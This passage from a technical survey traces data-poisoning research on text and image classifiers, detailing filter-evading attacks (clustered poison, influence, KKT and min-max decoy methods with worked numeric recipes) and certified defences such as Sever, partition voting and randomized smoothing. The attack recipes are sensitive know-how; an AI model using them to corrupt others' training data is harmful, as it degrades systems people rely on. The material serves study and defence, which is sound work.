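The upper bound assumes that loss on the training data predicts loss on new data, which is also less reliable for IMDB than for the MNIST-1-7 digits. The IMDB model has 89,527 weights and only 25,000 training reviews, while the MNIST-1-7 model has 784 weights and 13,007 training images. Limiting the size of the weights helps, but the approximation is weaker when there are several weights per example. The attack result doesn't depend on this assumption, because the 23% error was measured on held-out reviews.

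The argument does not cover neural networks. The derivation requires the defender to find the weights with the lowest possible training loss, which is realistic for an SVM because its loss is convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so training may settle in a local minimum above the lowest possible loss, and the third step of the derivation fails. Even if the defender could find the best weights, the attack and the bound would no longer be guaranteed to meet, because swapping the minimum and maximum can leave a gap when the loss is not convex. The later paper *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* instead derives its guarantees from the course of gradient-based training, without changing the model or the learning algorithm.

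## 2018 to 2021: attacks designed to pass the filters

The 2017 attack only had to pass filters that measure distance from a class average. Some other outlier filters should catch it easily, because it plants reviews on which the model has a very high loss. The same three researchers, now with Koh as first author, therefore built attacks that could pass five kinds of filter. They released a preprint in 2018 and a journal version in 2021. With 3% poison, their strongest attack raised the test error of a linear SVM from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails.

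### Five filters, and a score set by the best of them

Each filter scores every training example by how unusual it looks. The defender discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores and trains on the rest.

- The L2 filter is the sphere filter of 2017 under another name. Its score is the distance from the class average.
- The slab filter also comes from the 2017 paper, and measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.
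- The loss filter trains an SVM on everything, poison included, and uses each example's hinge loss under that model as the score. The defender throws out whatever the model fits worst and trains again.
- The SVD filter takes its name from singular value decomposition, a way of finding the few directions along which a dataset varies most. It assumes that genuine examples lie close to the space those directions span, and scores an example by how far it lies outside. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to leave 5% of the variation unexplained.
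- The nearest-neighbours filter scores an example by its distance to the fifth-closest example in the training set.

The defender here has no oracle and computes the averages, the directions and the first-stage SVM from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Still, a 5% cut is large enough to remove every poisoned review if the filter ranks them as the most unusual. If an attacker splits 750 poisoned reviews evenly between the two IMDB classes, they would make up only about 3% of each class.

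The attacker does not know which filter the defender will use. Koh and colleagues therefore ran the five filters separately against the same poisoned data and took the lowest test error as the attack's score. An attack that caused 40% test error against four filters and 5% against the fifth would score 5%. Koh and colleagues did not test a defender who runs several filters at once.

None of the older attacks they tried could pass this test. One of them, alfa, adds copies of real examples with the wrong label, choosing copies that a clean model fits badly but the poisoned model will fit well. On Enron, with 3% poison and only the L2 filter applied, alfa raised the error by 2 percentage points. An attacker who controls only the labels seems able to do little damage once a filter is in place.

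### Why a cluster of poison looks normal

Outlier detectors work well on mistakes that arise independently, such as a garbled record or a sensor fault. But an attacker can place all the poisoned examples close together, and several of the filters then no longer flag them as outliers.

Under the nearest-neighbours filter, a single strange review that lies 20 units from everything else scores 20. Six identical copies of it each score zero, because each has five neighbours at distance zero, however far the group is from the genuine reviews. The SVD filter fails for a related reason. Enough copies of an unusual email make its direction one of the main ones in the dataset, so the filter treats it as normal.

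Clustering also weakens the loss filter, though less reliably. Fitting one isolated bad example reduces the total training loss only a little, but a model that fits one of 100 identical examples fits them all. Training therefore tends to fit the cluster, which lowers the loss on those examples.

The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade in this way, because a cluster hardly moves a class average when only 3% of the data is poisoned. Koh and colleagues therefore searched for the most damaging poison within both filters' limits.

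### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned examples, rather than spreading them widely through the feasible set, need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM. The proof assumes that the filter is fixed and that each class's feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Under these conditions, if an attacker can produce certain weights with some number of poisoned examples, the attacker can produce the same weights with no more than that number, using only copies of one positive example and one negative example.

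The proof uses the gradient of each example's loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At the weights where training stops, the gradients of the clean examples, the poisoned examples and the regularisation penalty add up to zero. Only one set of weights meets this condition, because the penalty makes the total loss strictly convex. The poison therefore affects the model only through the sum of its gradients, and any other poison with the same sum at those weights produces the same model.

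For the hinge loss, a positive example that scores below 1 has the gradient −x, which is its word counts with the sign reversed. Take two such poisoned reviews with the counts (4, 0) and (0, 2) for "funny" and "slow". Their gradients sum to (−4, −2), and so do the gradients of two copies of their average, (2, 1). The average also scores below 1 because both originals did. It passes the filter because the feasible set is convex. The attacker can therefore replace all the positive poison with copies of one point and all the negative poison with copies of another. Examples that score beyond the margin have a gradient of zero, so the attacker can drop them.

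The general version uses the Carathéodory number from convex geometry. This is the smallest number of a set's members that suffices to express any weighted average of its members. The possible gradients form two convex sets, one per class, so the number is at most two. The result also holds for logistic regression, but the proof takes more work because the size of a gradient depends on the example's score. For an SVM with k classes, the limit is k(k − 1) points, or 90 for the ten digits of MNIST.

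The theorem simplifies the problem by allowing fractional copies and assuming that the filter stays the same when the attacker merges the points. If the filter is fitted to the mixture, merging the points changes it. Koh and colleagues argue that this usually helps the attacker, because a tighter cluster looks more normal.

### Keeping whole-number word counts inside the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues had aimed for a smaller radius to leave room for the distance that random rounding adds to a review. Koh and colleagues instead calculated that distance and limited the total distance.

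Rounding quadruples the average square of a count of 0.25, from 0.0625 to 0.25, but raises that of a count of 2.6 only from 6.76 to 7. In general, a count x between the whole numbers k and k + 1 has an average square after rounding of

f(x) = (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1).

The average squared distance between the rounded review and the class average μ is then the sum of f(x) over all words, minus 2⟨x,μ⟩, plus ‖μ‖². The attacker requires this to stay below the square of the filter's radius. This constraint limits the use of small fractions of many words, because rounding them greatly increases the distance.

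The graph of f is a chain of straight segments through the square numbers. This turns the distance limit into a set of linear constraints, which standard linear-programming software handles well. Solutions to such problems tend to be at corners, which here are whole numbers, so the software returns counts that need little rounding. On Enron, this method added a few percentage points to the error the influence attack caused. The limit holds only on average, so an individual review can still exceed it and be removed by the filter.

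Rounding also hurts the attacker by scattering the copies of a point, because each copy rounds differently. Koh and colleagues compensated by repeating each rounded review two or three times. A defender could easily remove half to two-thirds of the poison by deleting exact duplicates, which none of the five filters does. The attacker could respond by varying each copy slightly, but the cluster would then be looser.

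### The influence attack

Koh and colleagues' most direct method follows the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues. It nudges the poisoned points in whatever direction raises the test loss. The name comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model changes when one training example changes. For a poisoned example x, the direction is

−gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ / ∂θ∂x).

Here g, the gradient of the test loss, measures how that loss changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and its inverse converts a push on the weights into the distance they move. The last factor gives the change in that push when the word counts in x change.

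As in 2012, the attacker starts with mislabelled genuine examples and alternates between moving them a small step and retraining the model. But if a step takes an example outside the feasible set, the attacker now moves it back to the nearest point inside.

Koh and colleagues changed the older method in three ways. They moved only two points, as the theorem permits, instead of the 124 that a 3% budget allows on Enron. They used the new treatment of rounding. They also replaced the hinge loss with a smooth approximation during the calculation, because the formula relies on second derivatives, and those of the hinge loss are zero almost everywhere. With these changes, 1% poison was enough to raise the Enron error to 13%, whereas 3% poison could not push it past 10% without them.

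The influence attack was still slow. The IMDB model has 89,527 weights, so its full Hessian would have about 8 billion entries. Koh and colleagues used a method that avoids writing out the Hessian, but each step still requires solving a very large system of equations, and they gave up on running the attack on IMDB. Like its predecessor, the attack can also stop at a poor local maximum.

### Choosing the wrong model first

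Most of that computation goes into working out which weights each version of the poison would produce. In the KKT attack, the attacker instead starts by choosing the weights the defender should end up with, called decoy parameters, and then looks for poison that produces them. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, trace the idea of aiming at a chosen model to a 2015 paper by Mei and Zhu, whose method still improved the poison step by step and could get stuck before reaching the best solution.

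Good decoy parameters have a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. The loss must be low because poison that makes up 3% of the training data can lead training to the decoy only if the decoy already fits the other 97% fairly well. If it fits the clean data badly, training will find other parameters that fit the combined data better.

To find candidate decoys, Koh and colleagues train a model on clean data and pick out the test examples on which its loss exceeds some threshold, meaning those it gets wrong or only just right. They flip the labels of these examples, add several copies to the clean data, and train again. The resulting weights are a candidate decoy. The flipped examples are used only to find it and never go into the defender's training set.

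A positive review that scores 0.1 shows why the recipe chooses such examples. Its loss is 0.9 with the correct label and 1.1 with the wrong one, so a model can switch sides on it at little cost. An informal argument puts a limit on that cost. Compared with the clean model, the decoy's average loss on clean data is higher by at most

(number of flipped examples / number of clean examples) × (the clean model's average loss on the flipped examples).

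If there are a tenth as many flipped examples as clean ones, and the clean model's average loss on the flipped examples is 1.1, the decoy's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.11 higher than the clean model's. Koh and colleagues generated 99 candidate decoys for Enron by varying the loss threshold and the number of copies. They dropped any candidate that another beat on both test error and training loss, which left 48. For IMDB they kept 18.

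### The KKT attack: making the gradients cancel

KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions identify the minimum of an optimisation problem. Here they require all the gradients to sum to zero, which is also the rule behind the two-point theorem. Once the attacker has fixed the decoy weights, the gradient of the clean data at those weights is known, and the attacker only needs poison whose gradients cancel it.

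Suppose there are 1,000 clean reviews, half of them positive. Forty of the positive ones consist of the single word "funny", and no other review uses that word, so we can consider its weight w alone. On clean data, training would set w to 1 and classify all 40 correctly. The attacker wants w = −0.2, which would misclassify them all.

At w = −0.2, each of the 40 reviews has a loss of 1.2, and raising w would reduce each loss at a rate of 1. Their gradients therefore sum to −40. Let the regularisation penalty be 10w², which has a gradient of 20w, or −4. The attacker needs +44 to balance the two. A negative review that contains "funny" four times has a gradient of +4, so eleven copies are enough:

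−40 − 4 + (11 × 4) = 0.

No change to w can now lower the training loss. If the filters accept a review that uses "funny" four times, 11 planted reviews (a budget of 1.1%) cause the model to misclassify 40 clean reviews, or 4% of them. Each planted review scores 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8 and has a loss of only 0.2, while each misclassified genuine review has a loss of 1.2. A filter that removes high-loss reviews would therefore discard genuine "funny" reviews and keep the planted ones.

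For a full vocabulary, the condition is

g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ = 0,

where θ is the decoy, g is the average gradient of the clean examples there, and λ is the regularisation strength. The two poisoned points are x₊ and x₋, and ε₊ and ε₋ are their shares of the budget. An exact solution inside the feasible set may not exist, so the attacker makes the left-hand side as small as possible. With the two shares fixed, this is a convex problem that ordinary software solves quickly, and Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the budget for each decoy.

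Knowing the decoy also helps the attacker get past the loss filter. That filter depends on the model the defender learns, which the attacker cannot predict while the influence attack is still moving the points. If the KKT attack works, the learned model will be close to the decoy, so the attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy. The attack can do damage even if the learned model does not match the decoy exactly. In the experiments, aiming for a very bad model that the attack could not fully produce sometimes did more damage than producing a less bad one.

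### Min-max with a decoy

At a budget of 3%, the 2017 attack can produce examples that the model never fits, which a loss filter easily detects. Koh and colleagues kept the procedure but required every poisoned example to have a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy parameters. Each round now finds an example that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well, so fitting it moves the model towards the decoy.

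To test the effect of this rule on Enron, they also ran the 2017 attack with the improved rounding and repeated points but no decoy. The loss filter limited the error from that attack to 10.0%. The min-max attack, which included the decoy, caused 23.7% error against the best filter.

Min-max also chooses the labels of the poisoned examples as it runs, whereas the influence and KKT attacks need a search over how to divide the budget between classes, which becomes impractical with many classes. On the full ten-digit MNIST dataset, min-max with 3% poison raised the test error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter, and to 15.2% against the L2 filter. Because min-max uses training loss as a stand-in for test loss, it suits only indiscriminate attacks. The influence and KKT attacks can target any set of test examples.

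Suya and colleagues later developed the same idea into an attack with a convergence guarantee. Their algorithm starts with a target model from Koh and colleagues' recipe, then repeatedly retrains on the data so far and adds the example whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target. They proved that the learned model approaches any attainable target as poison is added, and that the number of poison points needed grows with the target's excess loss on the clean data. This supports choosing targets that fit the clean data well. The KKT attack has no comparable guarantee and requires the attacker to fix the number of points in advance.

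In Suya and colleagues' experiments, the new attack came closer to the target than KKT with the same number of poisoned points. It also raised the error on a chosen subgroup more than KKT did, but the two did similar damage in indiscriminate attacks. Suya and colleagues required only that the poisoned points be valid inputs, so their results do not show how the attack would perform against the five filters.

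### Results on Enron and IMDB

The error rates below are for 3% poison and the most effective of the five filters. The attacker calculated the filter limits once, from clean data, but the defender fitted each filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

| Attack | Enron test error | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | – | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
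| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though the influence attack used a graphics processor. The 28-minute time for min-max makes it look slower than it was, because that is when it finished with its first decoy, and the error was already 23.0% by then. The gap between KKT and min-max on Enron, about 12 of the 1,035 test emails, is too small to rank them, because random rounding makes the results vary from run to run.

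With an error of 29.2% on IMDB, the classifier mislabels about 4,300 more of the 25,000 test reviews than it would without poison, or nearly six for every review the attacker planted.

The loss filter reduced the influence attack's effect on Enron by a few percentage points, partly because rounding can turn a count of 0.01 into a 1 and so raise an example's loss sharply. The SVD and nearest-neighbours filters added almost no protection, and Koh and colleagues said the influence attack would have done just as well without them.

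They also doubt that a more realistic model of genuine data would solve the problem. Even a defender who knew the exact distribution of the clean examples could be vulnerable, because in high dimensions an attacker can choose examples that are each plausible but all deviate slightly in the same direction. Together, these examples can shift an average or a classifier by a large amount.

### Why 23% and 29% are not directly comparable

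The rise from 23% in 2017 to 29% in 2018 can't be attributed to better attacks alone. The dataset, type of model and budget were the same, but the defences differed. Steinhardt and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters together, gave them the true class averages, and set each limit at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so about 30% of genuine examples fell outside it. Koh and colleagues applied one filter at a time, fitted it to the poisoned mixture and discarded only 5% of each class. A looser limit lets the attacker place poison further out, where each example does more harm.

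Other differences work in the opposite direction, such as the loss filter that the 2018 attacks had to pass and the 2017 attack never faced. The net effect on IMDB is unclear because neither paper reports both attacks under the same defence there. The Enron comparison (10.0% without a decoy, 23.7% with one) is better evidence that the attacks improved, because the defender was the same.

### When the attacker is wrong about the defender

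All of these results assume that the attacker knows how the defender trains. On Enron, Koh and colleagues prepared the poison for one training setup and then had the defender use another. In one test, the defender made only one pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch, and so did not reach the exact minimum. In another, the defender replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss.

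Four of the five filters gave the defender little extra protection in these tests. But the loss filter now removed much of the damage from all three attacks, because the poison had a low loss under the model the attacker expected and the defender had learned a different one. Koh and colleagues conclude that attackers should leave a wider safety margin by choosing poison with an even lower loss. A defender can easily improve protection by combining an unexpected training method with a loss filter, but only until the attacker finds out.

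For the 2021 version, the researchers also hid the test set from the attacker, who had to maximize error on the clean training data instead. Against the best filter on Enron, the error caused by the influence attack fell from 18.3% to 10.9%, by KKT from about 22.5% to 16.5%, and by min-max from 23.7% to 19.0%. The drop was largest for the influence attack, probably because it tunes its poisoned points directly to the test examples, while the others use the test examples mainly to find a decoy. Even 10.9% is more than three times the clean error rate.

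### Stronger regularisation can make things worse

Regularisation penalises large weights, which limits how far any single example can move the model. Koh and colleagues tested it as a defence on Enron by preparing attacks for a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09 and letting the defender use anything from a tenth of that to ten times as much. Under the L2 filter, test error generally rose as regularisation became stronger.

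The L2 filter uses only the positions of the examples, so it removed the same ones at every setting. The change must have come from training. Their explanation is that a model with small weights has less freedom to fit both the poison and the genuine emails, so it fits the genuine emails less well and the test error goes up.

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new data, and the usual remedy is stronger regularisation. If the attacks worked by making the model overfit to the poison, more regularisation should have weakened them. It mostly strengthened them, so Koh and colleagues suggest that the attacks do not exploit overfitting, and that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise choose.

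The evidence for that advice is limited. The results varied by attack. At the lowest setting, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, while min-max still caused 22%. Stronger regularisation sometimes made the loss filter more effective, because poison that had passed under the expected model now stood out. Some of the rise in error at the highest settings may also be due to ordinary underfitting, since a penalty ten times the value chosen on clean data could increase the error even without poison.

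In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) found that adjusting the regularisation penalty to the data helps the defender. Their defender used a small trusted dataset to choose the penalty's strength after the poison had arrived. The chosen strength rose as the attacker added more poison, and it dampened the attacks on logistic regression and on deep networks. The researchers argue that experiments with a fixed strength make learning algorithms look more fragile than they are.

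They also caution against comparing their results directly with those from 2018, because the threat models differ. Koh and colleagues' defender has no trusted data and relies on a filter to keep the poison close to the genuine examples. With such a filter in place, a stronger penalty may prevent less damage, but it still makes the model fit the genuine data less closely.

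## 2018 onwards: defences that come with a guarantee

The filters that Koh and colleagues defeated scored each example by its position or its loss. Neither score measures how strongly the example pushes the model's weights, which is what matters to an attacker. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a filter that measures this push directly. Other researchers limited how many models a single example can affect, instead of trying to find the poison. Both approaches come with proofs, but they guarantee different things.

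### Sever: filtering by gradient

At the weights where training stops, the gradients of all the examples and of the regularisation penalty cancel out. A few poisoned examples can therefore hold the weights in a bad place only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Sever finds such a group as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data, poison included.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
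3. Use singular value decomposition to find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

The one-word example of the KKT attack shows how Sever differs from a loss filter, which would remove the 40 genuine "funny" reviews and keep the 11 planted ones. Each planted review used the word four times and so had a gradient of +4, while each genuine one had a gradient of −1. The average over all the reviews is close to zero, so Sever scores the planted reviews 16 and the genuine ones 1. The attacker could lower the planted reviews' score to 1 by using "funny" only once in each, but would then need 44 of them to balance the gradients, more than the number of genuine reviews containing the word.

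A limit on total distance still allows a large shift in a single direction. This is why Steinhardt and colleagues added a slab to their sphere, and why Sever also checks one direction. The slab's direction is fixed by the class averages, while Sever computes its direction from the gradients again in every round.

Sever's guarantee requires the gradients of the clean examples to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the weights, and an average close to that of the whole population. The attacker may inspect the data and replace any fraction ε of it. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns weights at which the true average loss is nearly flat, with a slope of at most a constant times σ√ε plus the training algorithm's own error. If the loss is convex, this also limits how far the average loss can exceed its minimum. The limit on the slope does not depend on the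 number of features, whereas the error of most simpler methods grows with that number.

The theorem is too weak to use directly on text. Its version for the hinge loss limits the excess loss to about ε^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At ε = 3% that is 0.42, which is large because an average hinge loss of 1 already guarantees nothing about accuracy. This version also requires on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the number of features. For IMDB's 89,527 words, that is about 3 million reviews, but the training set has 25,000.

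The experiments are more encouraging. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the Enron emails and poisoned the data with Koh and colleagues' algorithm under dozens of settings. The SVM had an error of 3% when trained on clean data. With 1% of the data poisoned, the most damaging attack on Sever raised the error to 7.34%, while the most damaging attacks on the other defences they tried raised it to between 13.43% and 20.48%.

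With 3% poison, 42 of 48 attacks left Sever's error at 7% or less, but the worst of the other six raised it to 13.53%. In those six, some of the poisoned emails were on the correct side of the margin after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After Sever removed the other poisoned emails, the model changed and the undetected ones had large gradients. Sever had run for two rounds, and a third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

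These results make Sever look somewhat better than it is. Sever used the true value of ε to decide how many emails to remove, and a real defender would have to guess it. The researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They reported results for the attack that damaged Sever most, but none of the attacks optimised its poison against Sever's own scores. The section on deep networks describes how Sever performs against a later attack, Gradient Canceling.

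### Guarantees on overall error and on single predictions

Sever's theorem and the 2017 bound both limit the average loss, so an attacker may still be able to change the model's answer for one chosen input. On the Dogfish photographs, the 2017 attack could raise the overall error to no more than 4% against an oracle filter, even at ε = 30%. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, instead took one test photograph at a time and flipped training labels until the model's answer for that photograph changed. Against an undefended model, 23 flips or fewer were enough for more than 99% of the test photographs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and the attackers' powers differed.

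A loan applicant cares more about the model's decision on their own application than about its overall accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore proposed a pointwise certificate, which gives, for a single input, a number of changes to the training data that cannot alter the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong.

Pointwise certificates also guarantee a minimum overall accuracy. The certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and certifies against r changes. As *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) explains, accuracy on that test set cannot fall below this figure, however the attacker uses the r changes. The figure is cautious because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of r changes for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to use the same set for all of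 them.

### Deep Partition Aggregation: one example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation*, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, obtains pointwise certificates from a majority vote. The defender splits the training data into k parts and trains one model on each. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. The rule uses only the example itself, so adding a review cannot move any other review to a different part. The defender also sorts each part and fixes the random seed before training, so an unchanged part always produces the same model.

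An added example therefore changes one model at most. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. A prediction with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up is thus safe against

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

added examples, rounded down. If 700 models label a review positive and 450 label it negative, the lead is 250 and the label survives 125 added examples. At that point the count could be 575 to 575, so the exact number depends on how the defender breaks ties. If ties go to negative, it is 124. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

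The argument doesn't depend on the loss function, a filter or what the poison looks like, and it covers deep networks as well as linear models. It holds even if a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over a model. The defender doesn't need clean data to start with. If the 1,150 models above trained on data that already contained 100 planted reviews, the certificate implies that they would have given the same label without those reviews.

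The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. When MNIST's 60,000 training images are split into 1,200 parts, each model trains on about 50 images. Levine and Feizi found that a single model labels 77% of the test digits correctly. Voting cancels out many of the mistakes and raises the accuracy to 95.85%, compared with over 99% for ordinary convolutional networks trained on all of MNIST. For half of the test digits, the label is correct and certified not to change if up to 448 training images, or 0.75% of the training data, are added or removed.

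Splitting the data does more harm on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With 50 parts, the vote was right on 70% of the test images, and the median certificate was 9 images. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the median certificate to 5, because the models, though more numerous, were too weak to agree by a wide margin.

### What a certificate for IMDB would take

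The 2017 attack added 750 reviews. A prediction needs a lead of 1,500 votes to be guaranteed against that many, so the defender needs at least 1,500 parts. With 1,500 parts, each would hold about 17 reviews, and the certificate would apply only to reviews on which all 1,500 models agreed.

Models trained on 17 reviews will rarely be unanimous. If 80% of them vote for the correct label, it leads by 60% of the number of parts, so a lead of 1,500 requires 2,500 parts with 10 reviews each. If 60% vote correctly, it requires 7,500 parts with about three reviews each. Smaller parts make weaker models, which need still more parts to reach the same lead. A bag-of-words model with 89,527 weights can learn little from 10 reviews, since most of their words have nothing to do with sentiment. Voting could certify many IMDB predictions against a few planted reviews, but probably not if 3% of the training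 reviews were planted.

A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then under any defence, a training set of N examples can tolerate poison only in proportion to N/n. With 25,000 reviews and 750 planted ones, the learner would have to classify a review correctly after training on about 33 others, give or take a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

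Computation is a smaller obstacle. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, noted that a model trained on less data can also be smaller. The computation a network needs grows with the square of its width, so they divided the width by the square root of the number of parts the data was split into. On 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. The narrow networks were slower at labelling 50,000 test images in batches of 128, taking 119 seconds instead of 15. But 16 votes can certify a prediction against no more than 8 added photographs.

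### Overlapping training sets

Bagging gives each model a random sample of the training data instead of a fixed part. The samples overlap, so one planted review can affect many models, but the attacker can't choose which ones. With partition voting, an attacker who knows the hash function can put each planted review in a different part. If each bagged model drew 17 reviews at random from the 25,000 genuine and 750 planted ones, about 60% of the samples would contain no planted reviews.

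The certificate for bagging holds at a confidence level that the defender chooses, because a defender can train only a finite number of models and must estimate how the vote would go over all possible samples. Levine and Feizi report that bagging's median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were smaller than those of their own method. Chen, Li and colleagues later derived a tighter certificate for bagging in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which covers random selection in general.

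*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced finite aggregation, in which the defender cuts the data into smaller parts and gives each part to several models in a fixed pattern, so the models' training sets overlap. A poisoned example then affects a preset group of models. Some of these may already be voting for the runner-up, so the attacker gains less than in the worst case for separate parts. Another extension holds a run-off between the two leading classes, which improves the certificates when there are many classes but changes nothing in sentiment classification, which has only two.

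### Random noise against flipped labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate covers an attacker who can change labels but not texts. It uses randomized smoothing, a method that researchers had developed to protect trained models against manipulated inputs. In principle, the defence trains a very large number of models, each on a copy of the data in which each label flips with probability q, and lets them vote. A few malicious flips change the distribution of these noisy copies only slightly, so they cannot overturn a large majority.

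If a share p of the models votes for the winning label, the simplest form of the certificate covers

r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

flipped labels, rounded down. The majority has to be enormous. At q = 10%, certifying a prediction against a single flip takes a majority of about 99.3%. Certifying it against ten flips allows only one dissenting vote in about 7 quadrillion. A tighter version of the formula covers roughly twice as many flips for the same majority.

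No one could count that many votes, so Rosenfeld and colleagues chose a model for which they could calculate the outcome, a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and a standard inequality from probability theory limits how often random flips can push this sum to the wrong side. The procedure doesn't require training any noisy models, and the certificate holds with certainty.

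They tested it on IMDB, using as features the average of ready-made numerical representations of the words in each review. With no attack, the classifier had an error of about 21%, close to the 23% that the bag-of-words SVM reached under the 2017 attack, up from 12% on clean data. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the features, which average words that express an opinion with many that do not, and expect better features to improve the result considerably. The noise was not the main cause, since raising q from 1% to 10% reduced the accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. The certificate would not apply to the 2017 attack, because that attack adds reviews.

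Voting also does better when an attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn features from all the examples without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With this method, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy and certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues.

### Differential privacy

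Differential privacy is a property of randomised training that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(training on A gives an outcome in S) ≤ e^τ · P(training on B gives an outcome in S).

Researchers usually call the privacy parameter ε, but this report uses τ to avoid confusion with the poisoned fraction. Adding random noise during training, or to the finished weights, can provide differential privacy.

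If no single training example can change the outcome much, a few poisoned ones cannot either. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) builds a defence on this principle and shows that the protection weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. One poisoned example can multiply the probability of a given outcome by at most e^τ, and r of them by at most e^(rτ). Suppose τ = 0.1 and training on clean data would produce a certain bad model with probability 0.1%. Ten poisoned examples can raise this to at most 0.27%. With 100, the factor is about 22,000 and the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. To limit 750 poisoned reviews to the same effect as ten, the defender would need a τ of about 0.0013, and lowering τ means adding more noise, which reduces accuracy.

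In the paper's experiments, attacks on private learners succeeded once the attacker could poison enough examples. They did less damage than the theory allows, so either the theory overestimates the possible damage or better attacks exist.

### Certifying ordinary training

These pointwise certificates all require the defender to change how the model learns or predicts. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify ordinary gradient-based training instead. Their method tracks an interval for every weight, containing every value that an allowed attack could produce. At each training step, it calculates how far the poison could move the average gradient and widens the intervals accordingly.

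Suppose a batch contains 100 examples, the attacker may replace three of them, and training clips every gradient to between −1 and 1. Each replacement can shift the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so together they can shift the average by at most 0.06. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step widens each weight's interval by at most 0.006 on each side. The next step starts from the wider intervals, so the gradients of the clean examples are uncertain too. After training, the method certifies an input's label if every combination of weights within the intervals gives that label.

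The method typically less than doubles training time, but the intervals quickly become too wide because it assumes the attacker can choose the worst replacements separately for every weight, which no actual set of poisoned examples could achieve. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data. On MNIST with flipped labels, partition voting with 3,000 models gave stronger certificates in every case, but it took about 20 hours, while their method took seconds.

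Their largest certified examples are image networks in which only the final layers train on the suspect data. One was a small network for retinal scans, with two convolutional layers and batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch came from a disease class that an attacker might have poisoned. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to lower the certified accuracy to that of the network before this final round of training. They also trained a network on IMDB, with features from the language model GPT-2, but used it to test private predictions, not resistance to poisoning.

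Exact calculations are possible only on a much smaller scale. In one test with 128 data points, 10 model weights and one flipped label, the interval method took 2 seconds. An exact optimisation took 54 minutes and produced intervals with a total width 22 times smaller. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, extended this to a single optimisation problem that covers the attack, every training step and the final predictions. Its solution gives the worst possible attack and an exact limit on the damage. They did this for small linear models, and the result holds only for one random seed and one order of the data.

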